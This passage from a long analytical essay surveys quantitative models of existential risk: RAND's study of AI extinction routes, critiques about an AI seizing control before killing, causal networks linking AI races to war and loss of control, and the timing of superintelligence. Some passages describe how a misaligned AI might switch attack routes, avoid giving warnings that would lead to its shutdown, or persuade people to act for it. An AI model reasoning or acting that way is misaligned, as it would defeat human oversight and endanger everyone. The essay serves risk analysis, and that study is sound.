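The risk falls to 8% if s is zero and to 9% if s is 50%, but stays at 10% if s is 100%. Even then, the defence removes 1.5 points of other risk by stopping half of the pandemics that don't involve misaligned AI. But a table that counts every pandemic under pandemics would hide the problem. Its pandemic row would fall from 7% to 3.5% as before, while its AI row would rise from 6% to 8%.

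RAND's findings give some reason to expect s to be below 100%. Nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction, and geoengineering would take a long campaign that somebody might notice. A failed attack could also alert people, who might then shut the AI down, though an AI that anticipated this defence would give no such warning.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) disputes the premise behind this reasoning, pointing out that Vermeer's team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three fields. That assumption required the researchers to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves. A reader answered that the Observatory had named no fourth method, and that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools.

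The reader's request for a fourth method is reasonable, since anyone could dismiss any defence by appealing to unknown methods. But the Observatory can show that the study is incomplete without one. Three examples cannot establish that s is low, and the fact that three analysts failed to think of another is weak evidence about what a system that could outthink them might find.

The answer probably depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose half of the stopped attempts come from systems that are barely able to mount one and would succeed by another route 20% of the time. The other half come from systems that would always succeed by another route. The average s is then 60%, and the defence lowers AI risk from 10% to 9.2%. Someone who expects the first dangerous systems to be only slightly more capable than people should value such defences more than someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence.

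When an attack combines several threats, the value of a defence against one of them depends on which other defences exist. If a plan needs both a pandemic and nuclear weapons, blocking either one defeats it, and blocking the other as well adds nothing. If either would be enough, only blocking both helps. A funder therefore cannot work out the value of a defence by assessing one threat on its own.

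Switching routes should do less to undermine measures aimed at the four capabilities, because every route needs all four. In the example, halving the chance that an AI has the objective of extinction would lower AI risk from 10% to 5%, while the pathogen defence would lower it to 8% at best. This reasoning holds only if the team's list of capabilities is right. The Observatory doubts part of the list, arguing that an AI without capable robots could hire people or talk them into doing the work. A strong ability to persuade would then partly replace control over machines, at least until too few people were left.

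### Control before killing

The Observatory's other main objection is that an AI does not have to kill everyone to defeat humanity. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a comparable way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

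One commenter complained that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately restricted its study to extinction. The complaint is fair if the Observatory's argument is taken as a criticism of RAND's physical findings, because a surrender would not change the physical effects of a nuclear winter. But the Observatory is right that the difficulty of killing eight billion people who are resisting is weak evidence of how hard it would be for an AI that already ruled them. The Dutch example is less helpful on how easily control might be lost, since an invading army was already in the country. It also understates how lasting the loss could be, because the Netherlands had allies who eventually drove the occupiers out and humanity would have none.

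The calculation also depends on whether the AI takes control before or after it uses a weapon. By Ord's dating rule, a permanent loss of control is already the existential catastrophe, so it belongs in the AI row whatever weapon the AI uses afterwards. Pandemic defences would then achieve little, because the AI would control the laboratories and hospitals that provide them. The 40% in the example should therefore include only cases in which the AI uses a pathogen while people can still respond. RAND's study does not estimate that share.

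### The 2024 assessment

A year earlier, RAND had published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), after a 2022 US law required an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years. It covered six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues considered AI unlike the other five because it has no physical effect of its own. They wrote that it acts "like pouring gas on a fire".

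In most of the examples that Willis and colleagues give, AI would raise the probability of another catastrophe, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. An AI tool's false alarm might set off a nuclear war, or a government might start one because it overestimates how well AI can find its enemy's weapons. AI might spread knowledge that helps people make pathogens, although attackers would still need equipment and laboratory skill. A table of risks would count these cases under nuclear war and pandemics, leaving little under AI except the disempowerment of humanity. Willis and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years. They asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, and Vermeer's team tried to answer a similar question.

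Willis and colleagues name interactions among hazards as one of four factors that change the overall risk. A severe pandemic could raise the chance of war, and a war could leave countries unable to cooperate in deflecting an asteroid. AI could make several hazards worse or help people manage them, for example through new vaccines. Willis and colleagues describe these links only in words, and do not assign them conditional probabilities or calculate a combined total.

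The RAND researchers deliberately did not quantify these risks, because they found little evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI risk. They believe nobody has a credible probability distribution even for global nuclear war. Leaving out estimates avoids false precision, but an emergency planner cannot tell from the study whether AI might raise the risk of nuclear war by a tenth or tenfold, or whether AI's help with vaccines would outweigh its help to attackers.

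## Causal models in which AI and other hazards worsen each other

Willis and colleagues described in words how one hazard can make another worse. Other researchers have drawn such links as causal models, in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it makes more likely or more severe. One of the earliest models does not involve AI, but it clearly shows a danger that specialists in single hazards would miss.

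### A double catastrophe

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, imagine a world that has failed to cut its emissions and uses geoengineering to cool the planet instead. Aircraft or other devices put particles into the upper atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. This might cost only several billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If they stopped, temperatures would rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the current rate, until they reached the level they would have had without geoengineering.

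Society would have a strong reason never to stop. But a nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy its ability to continue, and the rapid warming would then hit people already struggling to survive. They might not know which crops to plant from one year to the next. Baum and colleagues think that in the worst case, humanity could go extinct.

A climate specialist who looked only at geoengineering might call it safe because nobody would choose to stop it. A pandemic specialist might estimate humanity's chance of recovery by assuming a stable climate. Both could be right about their own subject and still miss the double catastrophe, in which a pandemic ends the geoengineering for good and a climate disaster almost certainly follows. Ord's argument that two independent disasters will rarely coincide does not apply here, because these disasters are not independent.

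In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum lists what a decision about geoengineering depends on: how likely another catastrophe is, how it would affect our ability to continue, and how it would affect our ability to endure rapid warming. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a collapse from which humanity would otherwise recover, a 50% chance that it ends the geoengineering, and a 20% chance that the warming then makes recovery impossible. The risk from the double catastrophe is

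5% × 50% × 20% = 0.5%

Baum and colleagues conclude that society should use geoengineering only if a global catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone than with geoengineering. With these invented numbers, geoengineering would be worthwhile if unchecked climate change had a 1% chance of permanently destroying civilisation, but not if the chance were 0.1%. Baum proposes giving several groups the ability to release particles, which would lower the 50%, and cutting emissions, which would lower the 20% by making the sudden warming smaller.

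The 20% is especially uncertain. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) reports continuing debate over how serious and manageable such a shock would be. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that two disasters can also partly offset each other. For example, a nuclear winter during intense warming might bring temperatures closer to normal.

A misaligned AI could cause the first disaster in the double catastrophe that Baum and colleagues describe, for instance by wrecking power grids in a failed attempt to take control. Their own scenario does not include AI, and they give no probability for the double catastrophe as a whole. Someone who modelled AI risk alone might count the damage from the AI as a recoverable catastrophe and overlook the warming that followed.

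### From existing AI to nuclear war

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) covers AI systems that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. Its graph starts with these systems and links them, through their effects on power and information, to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pathogens, environmental damage and unaligned AGI.

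One path leads to nuclear war in four steps:

1. AI changes the balance of power between states. It may also help them break into each other's computer networks, which raises tensions further.
2. States that fear falling behind enter an arms race, cooperate less and invest in more dangerous weapons.
3. If the competition between two nuclear powers becomes military, a first strike becomes more likely.
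4. A nuclear war causes a nuclear winter and famine, which might kill everyone.

The cause on this path is AI in general rather than misalignment, because no AI system on it has to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Misalignment appears elsewhere in the graph, where the same arms race leads developers to neglect safety, which makes unaligned AGI more dangerous.

Causal paths that run through information are harder to classify. Social media algorithms that maximise time spent on a site tend to promote divisive and false content. If this content erodes trust in government, people may refuse vaccines during a pandemic or oppose action on climate change. The algorithms work as their owners intended, although the owners did not want a worse pandemic. If misalignment is defined by developers' intentions, this is again a harm from AI in general rather than from misalignment.

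The graph has no probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that an effect of AI may matter more if it affects more risks, which would make relations between states the most important because they affect five of the six. They call such deductions "speculative at best", and the caution is justified because counting arrows gives the carbon emitted in training AI models the same weight as a war between great powers. The graph also leaves out most of AI's benefits, because the paper is about how AI could increase risk, so readers cannot use it to judge whether AI makes a deadly pandemic more or less likely overall.

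### Small disruptions and a modest shock

Both of these models end in a recognisable disaster, such as a nuclear war. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a slower kind of failure. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe from AI is an abrupt event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence.

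The slower process starts with many AI systems each doing limited damage to part of the economy, politics or the military. The damage spreads, and problems in one area worsen those in another, while society becomes less able to repair itself.

Kasirzadeh describes this mechanism without equations, but a simple model from ecology shows how it could work. Let x be society's capacity to cope with shocks, from 0 to 100%. Each year society restores an amount equal to

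40% × x × (1 − x)

and AI-related disruptions remove a fixed amount, d. Recovery is slow when x is near 100%, because there is little to repair, and when x is near zero, because few working institutions are left to repair anything.

| Yearly damage, d | Capacity settles at | Capacity cannot recover from below | Shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 6.4 points | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
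| 8.4 points | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 9.6 points | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

When yearly damage rises by half, from 6.4 to 9.6 points, capacity falls only from 80% to 60%, but the shock needed to cause a collapse shrinks from 60 points to 20. If damage exceeds 10 points a year, repair can't keep up and society collapses even without a shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

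Most of the damage in the story comes from misuse, surveillance and automation that works as its owners intended. Misaligned systems could add to the damage, but the hypothesis does not depend on them. Kasirzadeh assigns no probability to either hypothesis and leaves probabilistic analysis to other work.

To test the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations, comparisons with historical data and a search for early warnings that society is nearing a threshold. The simple model suggests that slower recovery is one such warning, since capacity takes about three times as long to recover from a small shock when the yearly damage is 9.6 points as when it is 6.4. The hypothesis would gain support if societies took increasingly long to recover from similar blackouts or market crashes, especially where AI had done the most damage to jobs or trust. Quick recoveries despite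 growing disruption would count against it.

Such evidence would still not establish that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from COVID-19.

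A second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that acknowledging this complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic and helps people decide what to monitor. This reply gives a good reason to collect data on these effects, but it does not make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

An accumulative catastrophe is also hard to classify in a table that lists risks by cause. In the simple model, society would survive a natural pandemic that removed 30 points of capacity if yearly damage were 8.4 points, but not if it were 9.6. A forecaster who attributed the collapse to its trigger would list it under natural pandemics, even though society would have survived the same pandemic with a little less damage from AI.

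*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the same distinction for systemic risks. Its accumulative risks include mass unemployment, enfeeblement (people coming to depend too much on AI) and the concentration of power. It discusses race dynamics separately, alongside problems such as accidents and the difficulty of collective action.

### A race as a shared cause

A race to build powerful AI could increase several risks at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider such a race between the United States and China and warn that a country could lose it, that it could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the winning system.

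They describe several ways the race could lead to war. Faster automation of the military would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might also escalate into war.

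The same race could lead to loss of control because building unsafe AGI is quicker and easier than building safe AGI. Competitors would have less time for alignment research, would share less of it, and might loosen restrictions on their systems. The least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone. Misalignment is an explicit cause of loss of control, whereas the paths to war require only AI in general.

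The link to war is the more doubtful of the two. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. This disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. A model with a shared cause should therefore allow that cause to raise one risk while lowering another.

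Researchers also disagree about whether a race makes loss of control more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead this way.

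They also doubt that a full race is under way, though they fear that talk of a race could start one. China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues give no probabilities for any of these links. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but that figure does not measure how much a race would change the chance.

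### Filling in a network with three nodes

To estimate how a race affects the total risk, a modeller could use a network with three nodes: a race, a great-power war and loss of control. Arrows run from the race to both dangers, and another runs from war to loss of control, because a government at war might deploy a system it did not trust. The values below are hypothetical.

| Is there a race? | Chance of this | Chance of war | Loss of control without war | Loss of control with war |
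|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| No | 50% | 4% | 5% | 10% |

The chance of loss of control if there is a race is

90% × 15% + 10% × 30% = 16.5%

The same calculation gives 5.2% without a race, so the overall chance is about 10.9%. The network also gives the effect of preventing the race, if the race causes the differences between the two rows.

| Outcome | As things stand | If nobody races | Reduction |
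|---|---|---|---|
| War | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Loss of control | 10.9% | 5.2% | 5.7 points |
| Both | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 points |
| At least one | 16.2% | 8.8% | 7.4 points |

War and loss of control occur together more than twice as often as they would if they were independent. An analyst who studied only war would conclude that a treaty preventing the race reduces risk by 3 points, which is less than half of its full effect. Adding the separate reductions for war and loss of control would give 8.7 points, which is too high because it counts futures with both outcomes twice.

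Humanity might recover from either event, so these are not yet existential risks. If an existential catastrophe follows 5% of the time after war alone, 50% after loss of control alone, and 60% after both, the existential risk is 5.9% as things stand and 2.8% without a race. Even this small network requires ten estimates: one for the race, two for war, four for loss of control, and three for existential catastrophe.

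Some of the ten are hard to interpret. Hostility between two countries might cause both a race and a war, in which case a treaty against racing would leave much of the danger of war. If hostility explained half of the gap between 10% and 4%, preventing the race would lower the overall chance of war only to 5.5%.

Different estimates could also reverse the conclusion. If Aschenbrenner were right, the chance of loss of control with a race might be 3% in peacetime and 6% during a war, or 3.3% overall. Preventing the race would then make war less likely but raise the chance of losing control from 4.3% to 5.2%. The arrow from the race to loss of control does not settle this dispute, because it can represent either an increase or a decrease in risk.

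### Can a graph link anything to anything?

A sceptic might object that people can imagine a causal link between almost any two problems. For example, one could argue that social media weakens trust, distrust weakens governments, and weak governments handle every disaster badly. Because each step sounds plausible, readers may mistake a graph of such links for evidence when it only lists possibilities.

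Long chains are especially open to this objection because their effects shrink at every step. Suppose AI makes intense rivalry between states 20 percentage points more likely, the rivalry makes a great-power war 10 points more likely, 20% of such wars become nuclear, and 2% of nuclear wars destroy humanity's potential. Through this route, AI adds only 0.008 percentage points to existential risk. If AI also makes a race 20 points more likely, the values in the three-node network imply that it adds about 0.9 points through loss of control without war. The second route adds over a hundred times as much risk, though a graph might show both equally prominently.

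The best reply is that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. A modeller who omits the arrow from war to loss of control assumes that war has no direct effect on it. The modeller can still get the total right, since using the correct averages of 16.5% with a race and 5.2% without one gives the same 10.9% overall chance of loss of control. But the model would then imply that preventing war leaves this chance unchanged, whereas in the full network it lowers the chance to 10%.

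The reply is strongest for short links to large risks, where wrongly omitting an arrow could mislead a government about which policies would help. It is weaker for chains of four or five speculative steps, which a modeller can often leave out with little loss. The modeller should first roughly multiply the probabilities of the steps, though, because a chain of weak links may still matter if it ends at a large risk.

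*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a method that can help remove vague arrows from a causal graph. The modeller names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For nuclear war, the hazard might be a military warning system that relies on AI, and the event might be a false alarm that leads one side to launch. If nobody can name such an event for an arrow, the arrow probably does not belong in the graph.

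Chin also asks whether a risk involves feedback and whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence, such as political instability after mass unemployment. This classification can hide interactions if a modeller applies it too early. Chin treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as direct, linear harms from people misusing AI. A graph based on that description alone would leave out Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's path in which rivalry leads states to develop biological weapons.

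Chin's pathways are not meant to produce probabilities. For larger models, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests combining networks with Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer generates thousands of random histories and counts how often each outcome occurs. This avoids working through every combination by hand, since the number of combinations grows from eight with three yes-or-no nodes to over a million with twenty.

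A standard causal network cannot contain loops, so modelling feedback takes an extra step. If a race makes war more likely and the fear of war speeds up the race, the modeller can copy each node for every year, so that this year's race affects next year's fear of war, and that fear affects the race the year after. The computer can handle the extra nodes, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, unless the modeller assumes that the causes do not change each other's effects.

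## Trading AI risk against other risks when superintelligence is delayed

Most arrows in the causal models represent one danger making another worse. But an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, so delaying it would probably lower the risk from AI but prolong exposure to those dangers. Several modellers have tried to work out which effect is larger.

### State risks and step risks

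The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the distinction between state risks and step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and humanity incurs it once, however long it waits to move.

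Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as countries keep their nuclear arsenals. Building the first superintelligence is usually classed as a step risk. Synthetic biology is harder to classify because inventing a cheap way to make deadly pathogens is a step risk, but living in a world where anyone can use it is a state risk.

### McAleese's estimates

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese estimated a 50% chance that a superintelligence built immediately, in 2022, would cause an existential catastrophe. He thought the chance might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research. He also reasoned that it had to be above Ord's 10%, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk over the century. He guessed that each year of research would lower his 50% estimate by about 1%.

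He must have meant one percentage point, not 1% of the remaining risk, because he equated this rate with solving the problem in about 50 years. By "solving" he meant reducing the risk to something like 1 in 1,000. If the risk fell by 1% of its remaining value each year, it would still be 30% after 50 years and would take over 600 years to reach 1 in 1,000.

For the other side of the comparison, McAleese took his figures from Ord's table.

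| State risk | Per century | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risks other than pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Total | 0.32% | 0.003% |

A year's delay would thus lower AI risk about 300 times as much as it would raise these risks. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. At Ord's rates, the accumulated risk would be about 3%. But McAleese's model gives no reason to wait that long, because its AI risk is almost zero after the first 50 years.

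Future technologies matter more, because Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers combine to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treats these as step risks, which gives an argument for building superintelligence sooner. If superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it can help humanity through the other steps, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to survive all of them without its help and then survive AI as well.

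McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. Superintelligence could then arrive later without the other dangerous technologies arriving first, though McAleese acknowledges that this would take a great deal of international coordination.

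He concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and to increase it if AI risk is low. This rule can mislead because the effect of a delay depends on how much each risk changes in a year. If the other risks total 8% a century, spread evenly, they add less than 0.1 percentage points a year. A fall in AI risk of one point a year would outweigh that more than tenfold, even though total AI risk is similar to the total of the other risks.

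Step risks, however, arrive all at once. Suppose that a technology carrying a 3.3% risk, Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, is about to appear. A delay that ends before then avoids this risk, but any longer delay incurs all of it. Starting from McAleese's 50% AI risk, a delay that extends past the technology's arrival must last about 1.7 years to reduce AI risk enough to offset the added risk. The figure is 1.7 years rather than 3.3 because AI would have destroyed humanity anyway in half of the futures where the technology does.

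### When a year of delay pays for itself

To make the comparison general, suppose that people build a superintelligence after t years. Other existential catastrophes strike at a constant rate r until then, and the superintelligence causes one with probability a(t). If it doesn't, it is aligned and ends the other risks. Humanity's chance of survival, meaning that it keeps its long-term potential, is

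S(t) = exp(−rt) × (1 − a(t))

Delay shrinks the first factor and, if research makes progress, raises the second. The derivative is

S′(t) = exp(−rt) × [−a′(t) − r(1 − a(t))]

so a little more delay helps whenever

−a′(t) > r(1 − a(t))

The left side is how fast AI risk falls. The right side is the rate of other catastrophes multiplied by the chance that AI would have gone well, since another catastrophe makes no difference in futures that AI would have ruined.

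Ord's total of 1 in 6 and his 10% for AI imply a risk of 7.4% a century from everything else, if the two are independent. That makes r about 0.077% a year. With AI risk at 10%, the break-even point is

0.077% × 90% ≈ 0.07 percentage points a year

With AI risk at 50%, the break-even rate is only 0.04 percentage points a year, and McAleese's one point a year is about 26 times that. Even if his 1% were a relative reduction, AI risk would at first fall by half a point a year, still far above the break-even rate.

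These figures probably slightly understate the risk added by delay. Ord's estimates for other risks are averages over all the futures he considers possible, including some in which an aligned superintelligence arrives partway through the century and protects humanity. If that happened after 50 years in half of the futures, humanity would be exposed for an average of 75 years instead of 100. The yearly risk without a superintelligence would then be a third higher, and the break-even point would rise from 0.07 to about 0.09 points.

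Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived the same condition. If AI risk falls by a fraction k of its current value each year, people should wait until it reaches roughly

r / (r + k)

and then deploy the system. In Binder's example, r is 0.1% and k is 10%, so the acceptable AI risk is about 1%. The model never recommends waiting forever if r stays above some minimum, because humanity would eventually die out, and even a very dangerous gamble would be better than that.

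Binder also argued that the acceptable AI risk depends on who decides. A government that fears being destroyed in a nuclear war faces a higher r than humanity does. If it put that danger at 1% a year, it would accept an AI risk of about 9%. Binder warned that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, if it lowered the AI risk enough for such a government to accept it while leaving it too high for humanity.

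This can happen only if the government would otherwise have waited for a lower risk. Suppose that AI risk is 12% and the government's crisis will pass in two years. Without a new safety technique, AI risk would still be 9.7% when the crisis ended, and the government, now calmer, might wait until it fell to 1%. With a technique that halved the risk, the government would deploy immediately at 6%. But if the crisis were permanent, the government would eventually deploy at 9% without the technique, so the technique would make everyone safer.

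### Diminishing returns to alignment research

In the discussion under the original post of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a reviewer questioned the steady fall of one percentage point a year. The reviewer thought it would be very surprising if going from 50% to 49% took about as long as going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected diminishing returns, but thought that growth in the field and the increasing relevance of its work would cancel them out. He accepted that he might have underestimated the diminishing returns, and added an exponential curve to his graph.

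The break-even condition depends on the shape of the curve. The table uses a starting AI risk of 50% and other risks of 7.4% a century. Without delay, the chance of survival is 50%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 50 years | about 0% | 96% |
| 2% of its current value | 129 years | 3.7% | 87% |
| 1% of its current value | 194 years | 7.1% | 80% |
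| 0.1% of its current value | 140 years | 43% | 51% |

In the first two rows, the risk initially falls by one percentage point a year. Diminishing returns make the best delay much longer in the second row, because the risk takes longer to reach an acceptable level, but they also reduce the benefit of the delay. In the last row, waiting 140 years raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Even if a government could enforce a ban for that long, it would have little reason to do so for such a small benefit.

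### Would aligned AI end the other risks?

The same reviewer doubted that aligned AI would reduce every other existential risk to zero, but found a large reduction plausible. McAleese argued that very low risk follows from the definitions, because an aligned system would not be much of a danger and a superintelligent one should be powerful enough to deal with the other risks.

If aligned AI removed only a share s of the other risks, humanity would bear the remainder whether it delayed or not. The cost of delay would shrink to

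s × r(1 − a)

With s at 50%, the break-even point halves to about 0.035 points a year, so McAleese's assumption favours speed. If obedient superintelligence made the other risks worse overall, for instance by giving hostile states new weapons, those risks would be a further reason to wait.

Another commenter suggested that governments might go to war against an aligned superintelligence whose goals conflicted with their interests, especially if it were only moderately more capable than people. McAleese agreed that conflict could be more likely just before or after the first superintelligence is created. This danger belongs in a(t) because it comes with the transition. Waiting would reduce it only if governments used the time to reach an agreement.

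McAleese also assumed that the first aligned superintelligence would probably stop anyone from building a misaligned one later. Otherwise, AI risk would continue after the first launch and would partly be a state risk. A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones gives AI a constant yearly chance of causing extinction for as long as people use it. If that chance were higher than the yearly risk from the other catastrophes AI would prevent, each year of delay would make humanity safer over a fixed period, even if alignment research made no progress.

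### Do the other risks stay constant?

Weaker AI systems could raise the other risks before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that systems close to AGI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time is more likely to be an increase than a decrease, because new medicines take years to reach most people.

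If such systems raised the other risks tenfold, the break-even point with a 10% AI risk would rise from 0.07 to 0.7 points a year. McAleese's one point would still be enough, but somewhat slower safety progress would not. A pause would prevent this increase if it began before these systems existed, but not if it stopped only the final step to superintelligence. Reducing the other risks directly, for example through better pandemic defences, would make a long delay safer.

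A great-power war could also make delay more dangerous by raising AI risk, as McAleese notes. Suppose the chance of such a war before superintelligence arrives is 0.5% a year, and that it would double AI risk from 10% to 20%. Each year of delay would then raise AI risk by about 0.05 percentage points, nearly as much as the risk it adds from all other existential catastrophes combined. Alignment research would have to reduce AI risk by about 0.12 points a year to offset both.

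On the other hand, the danger might decline as societies become richer and spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) discusses the claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", which will end in either stability or destruction, and models state and transition risks separately. Bostrom summarises an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth can improve long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it raises risk in the near term. Delaying AI might then have another drawback, because it would slow the growth that pays for protection.

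Some critics think Ord's non-AI estimates are far too high. One puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 0.1% per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. That is over a million times as high, though it also includes unrecoverable collapse. If the non-AI risks were only a thousand times smaller than Ord thinks, almost any safety progress would justify delaying superintelligence.

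But a critic who also thinks that AI risk is far lower should not necessarily favour delay. If AI risk falls by a fraction k of its current value each year, delay helps when

k > r(1 − a)/a

On Ord's figures, k must be at least 0.7% a year. Dividing both a and r by 1,000 raises this minimum only to 0.8%, because there is also far less AI risk for research to remove. A low estimate for the other risks therefore supports delay only if AI risk is not equally low. Ord now supports a moratorium on superintelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

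### How much safety does a year buy?

The race model based on Carlsmith's premises implied that a year's delay would improve the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the fall in AI risk that McAleese estimated. Bostrom expects the benefit to depend greatly on when the delay happens. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

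In Bostrom's model, safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fairly quickly for about a year after that, and then more slowly over several years until it almost stops. A short pause just before deployment would therefore achieve more than an equally long one now, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends on the stages being roughly right, and they are assumptions that nobody has measured.

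A pause could also increase AI risk. Research might move to less careful developers or secret military projects. Computer chips might continue to improve, leaving a hardware overhang, meaning enough cheap computing power for AI to advance suddenly when the pause ends. McAleese worries that an overhang would let many small groups build superintelligence, including some that could not afford safety teams. In these cases a(t) would rise with time, and delay would add exposure to other dangers without reducing AI risk.

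### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom's paper is mainly about a different objective from McAleese's. He asks what would give people who are already alive the longest and best lives, and leaves aside the value of future generations. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it keeps their death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

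(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

When launch can wait, the main cost of delay is ordinary death. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, over 30 times the rate of existential catastrophe implied by Ord's figures. Bostrom's equations imply that a little more delay helps people now alive only if

−a′(t) > 2.5% × (1 − a(t)) − 0.07%

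The last term is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If AI risk starts at 10%, waiting breaks even when that risk falls by about 2.2 percentage points a year. If it starts at McAleese's 50%, the break-even rate is 1.2 points a year, so his estimated progress of one point a year would not justify waiting.

The next table compares the best delays for the two objectives when AI risk starts at 50%. The first column of delays comes from the break-even condition for humanity's survival, and the second from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

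| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of its current value | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 194 years | None |
| 10% | 40 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay AI by a century. The disagreement is largest when safety progress is slow, because people alive today would die before they could benefit from it.

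Bostrom's results also depend on how people value extra years of life. If they discount future years at 3% a year, the best delay in the first row changes from none to 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for much less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to none. Older and sicker people would generally gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer. A treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would make longer delays more attractive to everyone.

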